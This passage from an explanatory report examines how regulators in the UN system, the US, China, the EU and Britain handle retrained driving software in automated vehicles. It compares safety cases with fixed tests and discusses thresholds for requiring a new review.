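The European Commission has studied measures that might help. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it tested how well they separate crashes from normal driving, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure, distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, it would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time. But normal driving is so much more common than crashes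 that most alarms would still be false. The dataset also records human drivers, and an automated car may fail in other ways, such as keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead but not detecting a scooter.

Other countries have to rely on the authority that handled the update. When Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities also applied to those that receive approvals, the United Kingdom explained that they applied only to those that grant approvals. Relying on one authority spares 61 other countries from repeating its work. But a manufacturer can choose where to apply, and if that country's authority made a lenient decision about a retrained detector, the detector would be on the road in many other countries too.

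### Why the car may not learn on the road

Regulation 156 is written for updates with fixed content that someone can assess before drivers receive them. If the detector kept learning in the car, as NASA's controller did in flight, each car would soon have its own version, which no one would have assessed.

A paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, defines continuous learning as incremental training during operation and says that regulated safety systems do not learn this way. Instead, retraining produces a new version of the system, which must be validated, verified and assessed again before the manufacturer installs it under Regulation 156.

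The paper covers many of the same topics as a reference document that WP.29's informal working group on AI is preparing. The group has been listing definitions and uses of AI in regulated systems, and plans to submit the document to WP.29 in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A reference document can describe manufacturers' practices, but it would not by itself forbid other practices.

By September 2022, GRVA already held that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval before deployment. The carmakers' international association, OICA, supported this view at a GRVA meeting that month, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). An expert from the International Telecommunication Union added that developers would have to freeze such software and test it first. The US representative questioned the need to regulate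 AI at all.

If every new version needs approval first, online learning is impossible in practice. The manufacturer can still collect images from its cars, train a new network at its own premises and submit the result for approval, as happened with the scooter update.

The UN rules give less guidance on how to assess the network once the company submits it. The draft GTR's statement on AI was still under discussion late in the drafting, in December 2025, when OICA and the parts makers' association CLEPA proposed a clarification, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). In October 2026, Japan raised the difficulty of seeing how an end-to-end system decides, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. It suggested first agreeing on the problems, then considering whether these systems need their own requirements.

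A retrained end-to-end model would be a particularly hard case for Regulation 156, because retraining may change all of the driving at once. A company that retrains only a separate detector can at least argue that the planner and the brakes are unchanged.

### Other legal routes

The United States relies on self-certification and has no federal safety standard in force for automated driving systems, so a company that retrained its detector could install the new version the same day without NHTSA's approval. States can add their own conditions, as California did when it banned Waymo from its freeways.

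Self-certification lets a company repair a fault quickly, but the first independent check, an investigation that may lead to a recall, comes after the public has been exposed to the new software. Under type approval, an independent check comes first. This would have given someone outside Waymo a reason to ask what the new prediction method might have broken. It would not necessarily have caught the school bus fault, because an assessor would have had to think of testing a car whose software classifies it as blocking a stopped bus.

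The United States voted for GTR 26, but the vote did not change domestic law. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for ADS developers, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management and remote assistance. It has invited comments until 31 July 2027. It also intends to keep collecting crash reports, and sought renewed clearance to do so in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In Congress, a House discussion draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) would add a section on safety standards for automated driving to federal vehicle law.

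China has moved faster towards binding rules, publishing a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, the same day as the UN notice for Regulation 185. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told GRVA that the national rules build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions.

The rules for stopping safely are an example of this detail. A Level 3 system may ask a human to resume driving. If the person in the driving seat fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must turn on its hazard lights and let the person intervene. Nobody can turn the ADS back on without restarting the vehicle. Level 4 systems, which need no human to take over, must meet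 similar requirements and look for a safe area to stop.

An inspector can check most of these points in an afternoon and recheck them after an update. They apply once the car has decided to stop, so the safety case would have to address whether its detector notices a scooter. China regulates the updates themselves through another mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, which is similar in scope to Regulation 156.

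The European Union already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The Commission amended them in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The EU can also bring UN regulations into its type-approval system, and Inside Global Tech expects it to do so with Regulation 185 soon. Until then, manufacturers of driverless vehicles need approval under the EU's own rules.

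Britain is a party to the 1958 treaty but has added a separate authorisation step. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself and names a company that is responsible for how it drives. The Act's safety principles must aim for a standard at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, almost the same wording as in the UN rules. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle no longer qualifies. If an update caused this, the government could therefore act without reopening the type approval. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

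### Arguments or pass marks

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line" measure of performance.

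With a fixed test, everyone knows what counts as passing, two authorities should reach the same result, and a company can repeat the test after every update. But a manufacturer can also tune its software to pass that particular test. A list of tests long enough for a town shuttle would also leave out many situations a motorway lorry meets.

Carmakers want both flexibility and certainty. The Alliance supported the GTR and urged the US to vote for it. It welcomed setting outcomes and letting companies choose how to reach them, and objected to detailed process rules, such as documenting the qualifications of individual staff who work on simulations. But it also complained that the outcomes were too vague. Nobody has defined how well a competent and careful driver drives. The draft also required companies to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without indicating how many were enough, and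 the Alliance feared this could mean an infinite number of tests.

The Alliance found other requirements too strict. The draft stated that the ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions", and the Alliance replied that sensors get obscured, other people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. It also objected that US traffic laws vary between states and often call for judgement, so a federal standard can't simply require the car to obey them. It would prefer to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. That phrase is familiar in US law, but unreasonable risk is no easier to measure than competent and careful driving.

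Consumer Reports agreed with the carmakers that the comparison with a human driver needs objective criteria, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about oversight. It wants someone other than the manufacturer to evaluate safety cases so that they do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants companies to keep meeting existing federal standards rather than substitute a safety case for them. In its December 2024 survey of American adults, 68 per cent thought safety standards should be stricter for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 79 per cent supported a "vision test" to show that a vehicle detects people and objects as well as a human driver would.

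The survey shows that people want such a test, but not that anyone can design a good one. SMIRK's testers passed it against numerical limits of this kind even though it had trouble with the road worker, so a useful test would have to apply its pass mark to each group of people separately. The test would also need images that the developers have never seen, and the authority would have to replace them regularly as companies learn what is in them.

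AAMVA (2026), the association of US state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supported the draft's focus on performance over prescriptive rules. Richard Damm, who chairs GRVA, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety". The international motoring federation, FIA, was more guarded. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

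NHTSA has acknowledged, in a passage the Alliance quotes, that the "data, methods, and metrics" for ADS performance standards do not yet exist. Until they do, a safety case is the more realistic basis for a first approval. Fixed tests would be more useful for updates, because they quickly show whether the car has lost an ability. An authority could require a safety case for the ADS and a set of tests that every later version must pass.

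### How large a change needs a new review

The rules do not define how much an update must change a vehicle's driving system before the authority has to review the system again. In May 2026, the group drafting the rules listed "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects for later work, along with a review of mutual recognition, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group's successor holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

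The threshold for a full review largely determines whether authorities can keep up with new releases. As an invented example, suppose ten manufacturers each release new software every four weeks, and a full review occupies one team of assessors for six weeks. The authority would receive 130 releases a year and need 15 teams working without a break to review them all. If only one release in ten needed a full review, two teams would be enough. The Alliance doubts that any country can yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft called for. Its members would benefit from lighter reviews, but it is also true that nobody has much experience of assessing safety cases for driverless cars, and the regulation has yet to take effect.

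Reviews would delay urgent fixes even if the authority had more staff. Waymo approved its school bus fix on 30 October 2025 and began installing it six days later. A six-week review would have held the fix back until 11 December, and children would have kept encountering cars with the faulty software in the meantime. An authority could avoid the worst effects of this delay by letting a company immediately restrict where its cars drive, without a review, and by reviewing repairs before new features, though it would still have to check each repair.

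The size of a change is also hard to measure. The share of altered weights is useless as a threshold because retraining can alter nearly all of them while the car drives almost exactly as before. Counting new functions is little better, since by that measure the new prediction method in Waymo's August 2025 release might have looked like routine maintenance.

A better threshold would depend on changes in the car's behaviour. The company could run the old and new versions through the same large set of recorded and simulated scenes and report every scene in which the car now behaves materially differently. Many such scenes, or even a few involving children, emergency vehicles or stopped school buses, would trigger a full review. The method would miss any situation absent from the set, so the authority would have to add scenes from each new incident. GRVA has set up a task force on exchanging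 information about test scenarios, which first meets on 17 December 2026 and could help authorities build such a set together.

Carmakers want the threshold to be high. The Alliance asked for a way to make "incremental adjustments" to the ODD without full recertification, and warned that heavy documentation could slow updates that improve companies' systems. Consumer Reports emphasised that a company's safety claims must remain valid as its software and ODD change. These aims conflict only when a serious regression passes the check used instead of full recertification, so it is very important what that check measures.

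The Netherlands has suggested going further, with an AI management system that authorities would audit much as they audit safety management. The audit would cover how a company handles its data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the results. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, model updates would then not need re-approval. One audit could cover dozens of releases, which would solve the problem of pace. But according to the paper on AI in safety systems, each retrained version needs to be assessed again, and under the Dutch proposal the manufacturer would presumably do that assessment. The authority would then trust the process without seeing what it produced, and would depend on in-service monitoring to find releases where the process had failed.

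Other questions affect updates less directly. Britain has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Britain and its approval authority have also examined whether a supplier could get an ADS approved separately from any vehicle. Carmakers could then share one assessment, but retraining one model could change how several brands' vehicles drive at once, and it would be less clear who was legally responsible.

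A third British paper, on remote support, raises the possibility of new requirements for how an ADS must perform when the remote help it expects does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. Consumer Reports wants incident reports to state whether a car had remote assistance. An update can make cars ask for help more often without changing how they drive, so a threshold based only on driving behaviour would not cover such an update. The company would also have to report how many requests the new version makes and how many people are available to answer them.
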